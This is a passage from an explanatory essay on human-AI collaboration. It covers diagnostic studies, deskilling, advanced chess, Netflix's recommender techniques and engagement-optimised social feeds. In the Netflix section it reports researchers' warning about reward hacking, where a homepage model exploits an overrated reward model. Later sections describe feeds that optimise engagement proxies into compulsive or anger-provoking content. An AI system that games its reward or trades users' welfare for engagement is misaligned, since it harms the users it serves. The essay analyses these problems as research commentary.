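In the ECG study, medical professionals in Siena classified recordings of heartbeats with advice from a simulated AI. The professionals alone were right 59 per cent of the time, the AI 70 per cent and the pair 66 per cent. Algorithmic correction easily succeeded, with 71 good changes and 12 bad ones. Human correction failed, because the readers overruled the AI rightly 71 times and wrongly 102 times. In one other case, the pair was right although the reader and the AI had each been wrong. Overall, the pair gave 60 more right answers than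 the readers alone and 30 fewer than the AI, so there was augmentation but no synergy.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of their seven medical data sets. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed every time. They call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, so the pair loses the benefit of human knowledge.

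Their own counts suggest instead that people resisted bad advice well but rejected too much good advice. In the ECG study, the reader was right and the machine wrong in 83 cases, and the reader kept the right answer in 71 of them. The machine was right and the reader wrong in 173 cases, and the reader accepted the machine's answer in only 71. In the other three failures, clinicians resisted wrong advice at least 84 per cent of the time and accepted correct advice less than 40 per cent of the time.

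Clinicians behaved in much the same way in one of the successful studies, on ulcerative colitis, where they accepted correct advice only a third of the time. The pair still did slightly better than either alone, because the clinician was right more often when the two disagreed. This suggests that the harm from rejecting advice depends mostly on how often the machine is right in those disagreements. As the machine improves, it is right in more of them, so people who reject its advice just as often miss more correct answers.

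Clinicians' stubbornness may have been encouraged by the design of the seven studies, which all had them commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. All four failures also used a simulated AI. People can also defer too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that radiologists can defer too much but doesn't measure how much harm this does in practice.

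The two kinds of error need opposite remedies. Campagner and colleagues recommend that people give their own judgment first, and that designers make advice harder to accept without thinking. This should help radiologists who defer too readily. The ECG readers had already given their own judgment first, so making advice harder to accept would probably have made matters worse, and they needed a better way to tell when the machine was right.

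### Breast screening with and without AI

The strongest evidence of a benefit in ordinary medical practice comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for signs of cancer.

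Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who did not have cancer. The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the researchers could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, as they had planned, but could not establish a decrease. In an earlier analysis of the trial, cited by Sánchez, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

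This is augmentation by a demanding standard, since the comparison was with two people instead of one. But no women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so it is unknown whether the radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI would have done by itself.

The Swedish trial did not measure how well its AI would have done alone, and that score could be high. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The AI alone caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first human reader 43.7 per cent, although the AI correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3 against 95.2 per cent). The researchers followed the women for 39 months and used a different AI from the Swedish trial, so these figures cannot replace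 the missing score, but they make it risky to assume that human and AI together would have beaten the AI alone.

Even an accurate machine may not help people do better than they would alone. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

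Sánchez suggests that the difference between the two medical tasks is how easily a person can check the machine. A radiologist can recheck a suspicious spot on a mammogram in moments, but a physician checking a whole diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. This explanation is untested, but it fits the theorems. Algorithmic correction requires people to recognise a right answer they did not find themselves, and having a common goal does not enable them to do that.

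### How chess players lost their place in the team

A team's advantage over the machine alone can also disappear as the machine improves. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults chess programs, or engines, during the game. A separate format, freestyle chess, allowed teams to combine several people and engines. Engines were originally meant to calculate and check tactics while people supplied long-term strategy. Looking back in 2010, Kasparov stressed that good organisation could make up for weaker play, so a team that handled its engines well did not need the strongest player.

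As chess engines grew much stronger, conventional chess skill became a weaker predictor of who would win. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites evidence from human, mixed and engine-only tournaments that the useful skills became choosing, configuring and tuning engines rather than picking moves. The survey explains how a human–machine team can lose its lead, but it gives no series of results that would show when this happened in chess.

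Suppose an engine chooses badly in 20 positions out of 1,000, and a strong player would find the right move in 5 of those 20. Even with perfect judgment about when to step in, the player can add only 5 good moves. If the player also replaces 6 of the engine's 980 good moves with worse ones, the team does worse than the engine alone. As the engine improves, the player has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to spoil a good move.

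The person and the engine always shared the goal of winning the game, but their relative ability changed. A common goal makes synergy possible to define and worth seeking, but it does not ensure that both partners remain useful.

### Whether people keep their skills

The 2019 definition of hybrid intelligence also requires both sides to keep learning. A joint score can be good even when this requirement isn't met, because a person may do better with the machine while becoming worse without it.

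Colonoscopy is the best-known example. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI that highlights possible growths raised this share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied how experienced endoscopists who are used to such help perform without it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after, 1,443 in all. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

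The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who continued without AI, so a change in the season or in the patients could account for some of the difference. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Other researchers have since reported that endoscopists who worked with AI maintained their detection rates, with no evidence of lost skill. For now, the Polish result is still a reason to test people regularly without their tools.

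In an experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it, but then did worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which suggests that the design of the help matters as much as its presence. A student who wants to finish tonight's exercises and a chatbot that finishes them have a common goal, but that goal is different from learning mathematics.

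Loss of skill also distorts the measurement of augmentation. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations when working alone and 35 per cent with AI, a gain of 7 points. If their unassisted rate falls to 22 per cent and the assisted rate stays at 35, the measured gain rises to 13 points, although no patient is better off. To avoid this error, researchers need to test people without the machine before they start using it, and to keep doing so afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled estimates do not resolve the long-term effects on learning and skill.

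### When synergy is the wrong test

Some researchers reply that a pair can be useful without beating both of its members. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that no pair can do better than a machine that never makes a mistake, yet a person who simply follows that machine will be thoroughly reliable. A poor machine and a person with poor judgement can achieve synergy by doing slightly better together than either does alone, while still performing poorly. A pair can also do better on average while doing worse for a particular group of patients.

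Synergy also has a cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose to count it as efficient only if

Δ > λc,

where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better partner alone, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. In the colorectal study, the pair gave about 34 more right answers per 1,000 cases than the endoscopists alone. If consulting the AI added a minute to each case, each extra right answer would take about half an hour of an endoscopist's time. A clinic might gladly pay that to avoid missing a cancer. In Ferrario and colleagues' own example, a forensic laboratory compares voices on recordings for use in court. The examiner and the software nearly always agree, so further work together would improve accuracy only slightly while lengthening the queue of cases. The laboratory does better to rely on tested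 procedures, peer review and clear limits on when to use the software.

Accountability is another reason to accept less than synergy. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues said augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must make the final decision, the practical question is whether the machine improves that decision. But keeping a person in the loop does not automatically make anyone accountable. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note that it can be hard to trace who contributed what to a joint decision, and warn against systems that reduce people to rubber stamps.

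These are good objections to using synergy as the only test of whether to adopt a system. But a system must still reach results that neither side could reach alone to count as hybrid intelligence in the 2019 sense. The machine's own score also still matters, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping a human in control. In the ECG study, leaving the final decision to the readers produced about 36 more errors per 1,000 readings than following the simulated AI every time. A hospital might reasonably accept those extra errors to keep a doctor responsible for each decision, but it can only weigh that trade-off if someone has tested the machine alone.

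## How a recommender system learns what a person wants

In the medical studies, researchers could check every answer against the correct diagnosis. A film service, the taxonomy's example of common goals, has no correct answer to check against, because only the viewer can judge whether a film was worth watching, and many viewers never say. The recommender therefore has to infer from behaviour what would count as success. Assistance games describe this problem in the abstract.

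Netflix has published a good deal about how its recommender system learns what members want. Its own staff wrote most of this work, and they can run experiments on millions of members but also have a stake in the results.

### From one choice to the next recommendation

Netflix describes the basic cycle in its help pages. A new member may pick a few favourite titles to start with. The service then records what the member starts, finishes and rates, along with the time of day and the device. It combines these records with those of people with similar tastes to estimate how likely the member is to enjoy each title. It ranks the titles and arranges them in rows, with the strongest suggestions at the top and to the left. The service records what the member does next and uses it in the next ranking. Recent viewing counts for more than old viewing, and the system does not use age or gender.

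The order of titles matters because people look at very few before they give up. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Netflix now offers about 7,000 titles in the United States. In 2015, recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of hours streamed, and search accounted for the rest.

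### Matrix factorisation

A recommender system's data can be arranged in a table with a row for every member and a column for every title. A cell contains a 1 if the member watched the title and seemed to like it, and nearly all the other cells are empty. The system has to estimate what belongs in the empty cells. Matrix factorisation does this by giving each member and each title a short list of numbers, called a vector. To score a title for a member, the program multiplies the corresponding numbers in their two vectors and adds up the results.

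For example, a member with the vector (1.2, 0.3) gets these scores for two films:

- Film A (0.9, 0.1): 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.11
- Film B (0.2, 1.0): 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.54

The system ranks A first. The first number might reflect a taste for thrillers and the second a taste for slow dramas, but nobody assigns these meanings. Any such meaning comes from fitting the numbers to the viewing records.

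Now the member finds B anyway and watches it to the end. The target for B is 1 and the score was 0.54, so the error is 0.46. The program moves the member's vector a small step towards B's. The step is the error times B's vector times a learning rate, here 0.1:

(1.2, 0.3) + 0.1 × 0.46 × (0.2, 1.0) ≈ (1.209, 0.346).

B's score rises to about 0.59. Films with similar vectors that the member has never seen also move up, so one with the vector (0.1, 0.9) goes from 0.39 to 0.43. Film A still ranks first at 1.12, which is probably right because one evening is weak evidence against a long history.

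This example changes only the member's vector. In full training, the program also adjusts the titles' vectors using everyone's viewing, which is how one member's choices improve another's suggestions. It looks for the numbers that minimize the total squared error plus a penalty on large values, which keeps it from fitting every quirk in the data. The vectors also take less space than a full table. For two million members and 7,000 titles, a table has 14 billion cells, while vectors of 50 numbers for each member and title hold only about 100 million numbers in total.

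*Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, describes how matrix factorisation became a first choice for recommending what similar people liked, helped by a public competition that Netflix ran to improve its predictions. Netflix has since replaced it with newer methods. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of two million members to estimate how engagement would change if Netflix replaced its current system. Engagement would fall by 4 per cent with matrix factorisation, by 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent with random suggestions. By these estimates, matrix factorisation achieves two-thirds of the current system's gain over showing everyone the most popular titles. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth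 to viewers.

### What a skipped title means

When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, it relied heavily on explicit feedback, which members gave as ratings from one to five stars. A rating was also the main sign that a member had watched the disc. Streaming let the company record what people watched, when, and how intensively, as well as which titles they were offered but did not watch. These records are implicit feedback, which is evidence of what a person wants inferred from their behaviour.

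Implicit feedback is plentiful, but Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that it contains little solid evidence of what people dislike. A member who passes over a film may have no interest in it, but may also have seen it at the cinema, be short of time, or not have noticed it. A thumbs-down, which Netflix offers in place of low star ratings, is much clearer evidence. It tells the service to stop suggesting the title, according to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

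One remedy is to treat a missing play as weak evidence of dislike, which *Trends in Recommendation & Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2021) calls a "very soft" negative. Suppose the member from the example now skips film A, which has a score of 1.12. If the program treated the skip as a definite 0, one update would cut A's score to 1.03. If it gave the skip a tenth of the weight, the score would fall only to 1.11. Twenty skips in a row would still lower the score noticeably.

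A title that the member never saw on the screen is even weaker evidence, so the system needs to record what it showed as well as what people played. Otherwise it may overestimate how much people like a film that it showed more often. Suppose it shows one film to 900 of 1,000 members, and 180 of them play it. It shows another to the remaining 100, and 40 play it. The first film has far more plays, but only 20% of the people who saw it played it, compared with 40% for the second. A system that counted only plays would show the first film even more often, and the gap in plays would grow.

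Basilico, who leads the research team for the Netflix homepage, reports that his team saw the mix of recommended genres swing back and forth by increasing amounts and had to step in. One correction is to divide each film's plays by the chance that a member was shown it. This estimates how many plays each film would get if every member were shown it, which in the example is 180 / 0.9 = 200 for the first film and 40 / 0.1 = 400 for the second. The estimate assumes that the members who were shown the second film were typical. It is also sensitive to small changes, since one more play of the second film would raise its estimate by 10.

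### Spending recommendations to find out

Even with better arithmetic, the system can't work out how people would respond to a film it hardly ever shows, so it has to show the film to someone. A contextual bandit is a method for deciding when to do this. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because the method resembles a gambler who learns a machine's payout only by playing it. The context is the member and what the system knows about the visit. Each title is an arm, and the reward depends on whether the member plays and enjoys it.

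For each title, the program keeps an estimate of the chance of success and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Say film A has a 30 per cent chance, give or take 2 points, and film B, a new release, has a 25 per cent chance, give or take 10. A program that always picked the higher estimate would never show B. Basilico describes two alternatives:

- An upper-confidence-bound method picks the title with the highest plausible value. If that means the estimate plus twice the uncertainty, A gets 34 per cent and B gets 45, so the program shows B.
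- Thompson sampling draws a random value for each title from its range of likely values and shows the title with the highest draw. If the ranges are bell-shaped, B wins about 31 per cent of the time. Should more data leave B's estimate at 25 but narrow its uncertainty to 2 points, B would win only about 4 per cent of the time.

When the system explores, some members see a film that they are less likely to enjoy, and much of what the system learns benefits other people. Most members probably still gain overall, because they benefit from everyone else's trials, but nobody asks them whether they agree to take part. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt still listed how to add randomness effectively as an open problem. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Netflix now routinely randomises parts of the homepage to learn what people prefer.

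### Choosing what to reward

A bandit needs a reward, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt gave a business argument for one that would serve both Netflix and its viewers. Netflix's revenue came entirely from subscriptions that members could easily cancel, so they thought that maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got from the service. This suggests using retention, the share of members who keep their subscription, as the reward. Netflix has since started selling advertising, which weakens the argument.

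Retention turns out to be a poor teacher. Most members stay from month to month whatever the system recommends, and much of the monthly loss in 2015 came from failed payments, which have nothing to do with films. Small effects are therefore hard to see even in an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives different groups different versions of the service. If half the members in a test stay, the smallest reliable difference between two groups of two million is

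1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. A single suggestion has a far smaller effect than that. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, found the same difficulty at Google with return visits, which are sparse and only weakly connected to any one recommendation.

Netflix therefore trains its system on a proxy, a quantity it can measure soon after each recommendation and hopes will track long-term satisfaction. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang et al., 2024) explains how Netflix builds one. The simplest proxy is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, but a system optimized too heavily for clicks will promote titles with misleading appeal. A better proxy also depends on whether the member finishes the title and gives it a thumbs-up.

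These better signals arrive late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and a system that waits will be out of date, especially about new releases. Pan and colleagues train a second model to predict the missing feedback. In an invented example, the reward is 0.2 for a play, 0.5 for finishing and 0.3 for a thumbs-up. After two episodes, the second model estimates a 60 per cent chance of finishing and a 30 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. The provisional reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59, and the system revises it as the member watches more. The predictions still depend on early behaviour, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, but engineers find it easier to reason about a thumbs-up than about a complicated mix of viewing patterns. There is also good evidence for the general approach. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested a related method on a service with hundreds of millions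 of users and found that it did better than either optimising for short-term proxies or waiting for the full result.

By 2026, Netflix was using such rewards to train a model that composes the whole homepage. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a higher reward for a series watched in full in one night than for a film watched for ten minutes, and a negative reward for a title that a member abandons. In a live test, the new homepage raised the company's core engagement metric by 0.24 per cent, one of its largest gains from an algorithm in recent years.

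Wang and colleagues are also developing a version that uses reinforcement learning, with a model that predicts the reward for pages no member has seen. They warn of reward hacking, in which the system finds pages that the model overrates instead of pages that people like. To limit this, they penalise the system for straying far from the kinds of page that Netflix already shows, for which the predictions are most reliable. The penalty presumably also makes it harder for the system to discover good pages that are unlike the current ones.

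### GenRec

The latest step is to have a large language model rank the films. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) train a publicly available model in two phases. The first teaches it about Netflix's catalogue and its members' behaviour in general. The second, which Netflix repeats more often, trains it to rank.

The system writes out a member's history as text that details long plays and thumbs-up, condenses binges, and omits very short plays. By choosing what to include, the engineers cut a typical history from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,700, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model turns this text into a vector and combines it with a learned vector for each title to score the entire catalogue at once. This keeps the basic structure of matrix factorisation, except that the program now computes the member's vector afresh from a written history.

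Training on raw histories alone could lead the model to favour bingeing over discovery, or immediate clicks over reasons to come back. In *GenRec*, Li and colleagues therefore multiply the training loss for each example by a weight based on several reward signals. One group of signals estimates how strongly a given kind of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. The other group adjusts the balance between films, series, games, live events and podcasts to suit the company's business aims, which a viewer who only wants films may not share. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also combines several reward signals, for a platform where people discover images, on the grounds that no single signal fully captures long-term value.

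The live test compared GenRec with the existing ranking model on about 10 per cent of Netflix's traffic for four weeks. GenRec improved short-term and long-term metrics by statistically significant amounts, including 0.006 per cent on the core metric. If that metric were viewing time, someone who watches an hour a day would watch about a fifth of a second more. On past data, GenRec improved the mean reciprocal rank by about 1.6 per cent. This measure averages a score that is 1 if the title a member went on to choose was ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

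Viewers would not notice such gains. More importantly, a language model matched a system that engineers had tuned for years, while using about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in the ranking phase. That fraction excludes the data for the first phase. That phase improved offline ranking by 10 to 20 per cent over an off-the-shelf model. The second phase added another 35 to 50 per cent at first and about 80 per cent after two weeks. The gain grew because a model that has stopped learning soon falls behind new releases and changing interests.

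### What the common goal changes in the design

A recommender can treat behaviour as honest evidence because viewers, unlike patients who exaggerate pain to a triage program, gain nothing by misleading it. Watching a dull film to mislead it would waste an evening and make later suggestions worse. Errors come from ambiguous behaviour. Several people may share one profile, and young children replay the same film many times, which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say can lead to very strange suggestions.

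For the same reason, viewers gain by revealing their tastes. Picking favourites at the start, keeping a separate profile and pressing thumbs-down all take little effort and improve later recommendations. The service in turn shows some of the reasons for its recommendations, with rows labelled "Because You Watched" and a picture or an award chosen to help viewers judge whether a title suits them.

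A recommender succeeds if viewers are satisfied later, so Netflix's tests in 2015 typically lasted two to six months. Netflix preferred to test on new members, since existing members may respond to a change simply because it is new. The test for synergy does not apply, because a recommender cannot be scored without a viewer. Researchers can only compare viewers who have a better recommender with viewers who have a worse one.

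In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Netflix's recommender system among 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the system as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test. The second group watched for 0.37 per cent longer, completed 1.3 per cent more titles and gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up. Because completions and thumbs-up rose along with viewing time, the extra viewing was probably not just aimless. But the share of titles that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because better suggestions led people to try more titles they would otherwise have passed over.

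The main weakness is the proxy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt noted that counting hours gives a series of 60 one-hour episodes thirty times the credit of a two-hour film, while counting titles gives them equal credit, which may overvalue the film. The two Netflix papers of 2026 show that the problem remains. *GenPage* treats a one-night binge as a sign of strong satisfaction, whereas *GenRec* adds rewards partly to avoid recommending too much bingeing. Pan and colleagues report that models which score better on past data often do no better, or do worse, in live tests, usually because the proxy does not match long-term satisfaction. A live test can reveal such a proxy when engagement or retention fails to rise, but not a mistake that both measures share, such as counting an evening the viewer later regrets as a success.

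## Where recommender systems and their users want different things

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can run a recommender that counts viewing they regret as success. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

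### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. A reflective self judges whether the time was worth spending, and an impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without really deciding to. The reflective self can end the session only when an item lacks that appeal. Four numbers describe the situation:

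- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the items are worth nothing to the user and each one costs W, but the session continues until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The average session length T and the user's average welfare S are therefore

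T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A user who expects S to be negative stays away, which makes both numbers zero. The table gives some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session (T) | User's welfare (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.92 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| More compulsive content | 0.90 | 0.714 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
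| Very compulsive content | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Making content more interesting can lengthen the average session from 10 items to 12.5, and so can making it more compulsive. The user gains 2.5 from the first change but loses 2.5 from the second. A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell the two changes apart, even if it predicts those lengths perfectly.

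Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a company can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no welfare. As long as S is above zero, a slightly more compulsive feed will keep the user for longer, so a company that maximises session length makes the feed more compulsive until S reaches zero. In the example this happens at p = 10/11, with 20 items per session. Beyond that point the user quits altogether, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

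Some compulsive appeal may be good for the user, since content that is hard to put down is often enjoyable too. Suppose v = 2 + 0.4p, so v rises with p. Welfare then peaks at 11 instead of 10, when p = 0.5. But sessions are longest at about p = 0.93, where welfare is again zero.

Retention, which Netflix hopes its proxies will track, would help only a little in this model, because a user who gets almost nothing from the service returns as reliably as one who gets a great deal. The company learns of the problem only when the user leaves.

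Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the problem is likely to be common because quick emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgements. A system that gets better at prediction may therefore get better mainly at predicting impulses. Lerman also links this to political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

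The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, and not everyone will accept that. Someone who watches silly videos to relax and later says they should have read a book may simply have been enjoying themselves.

### Actual and ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested how people respond to recommendations based on their actual or ideal preferences. They showed 898 people posts of 52 news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants an article chosen by one of the recommenders or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504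 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. For example, the ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference recommender was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal.

Fifty-two per cent of people chose to read the article when it matched their predicted actual preferences, compared with 40 per cent when it matched their ideal ones. All participants then had to read their recommended article. On a seven-point scale, readers of the actual-preference articles enjoyed them more (4.02 against 3.52), but readers of the ideal-preference articles felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87). The ideal-preference group also said they would pay 19 per cent more for the service and were slightly more likely to use it again.

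Each person read only one article, and nobody had to pay what they offered. People may also have given answers that made them look good. Still, the results suggest that recommendations based on clicks can differ from those based on considered judgements. The difference in enjoyment also suggests that people would lose some pleasure if a recommender served only their ideals.

### Evidence from Twitter and X

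Three studies examined the feed of Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Their data come from February 2023, summer 2023 and autumn 2024. X has since changed how it ranks posts, so the findings may not describe the current feed well.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like each one.

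Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but participants in this study liked the ranked tweets only slightly better overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the ranked tweets as a whole were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). The participants were online workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the effects may differ in size for other users.

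In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at what people value in life. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. For each user, they compared how the 19 values ranked in the survey with how they ranked in the posts. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

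The average correlation between users' values and those expressed in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between users' values and those that X's ranking promoted from among those posts was −0.15. The ranking therefore pushed the selection away from users' values, but the resulting feed may not have opposed them overall, because the followed accounts already leaned towards them. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was −0.20 and 0.04 respectively. The difference between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that the ranking works against everybody's values.

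Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies were only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argued with a post could therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

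This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The analysis used 961 engagements from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the explanation. Stanford University's news release *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* states more broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which does not fit the data on likes and reposts.

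X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has partly confirmed the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the system's predictions of replies had been the largest source of posts that provoke anger. X had recently given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and Bier said the change cut anger-provoking posts by an order of magnitude, a figure that comes from the company itself.

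In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but did not significantly change reported wellbeing.

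People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties stayed the same. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their views. This may be because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after the switch. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have differed from the rest in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

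This result complicates the other two studies, which treat the accounts people follow as their own choices, because the ranking had probably already shaped some of those choices. It also complicates any test that compares a person's goals with a machine's, since such a test assumes that the person's goals stay fixed while the machine is working.

### The case for engagement

Companies have good practical reasons to rank by engagement. They have plenty of data on what users do but little explicit feedback, and what users say can mislead. Someone who values tolerance may still want to know what intolerant politicians are doing, so a survey of personal values is a poor guide to the news that person wants.

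Ranking by stated preferences may also narrow what people see. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly 20 they had rated. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own ranking, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other side.

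The simulation may exaggerate the problem because there were only 20 tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been civil tweets from opponents. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This version also added a goal that users had not stated, because the designers thought less hostility was better.

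### Repairs

Some of the researchers who studied users' values on X have also built a tool that ranks posts by those values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If a user gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and the other values 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3.

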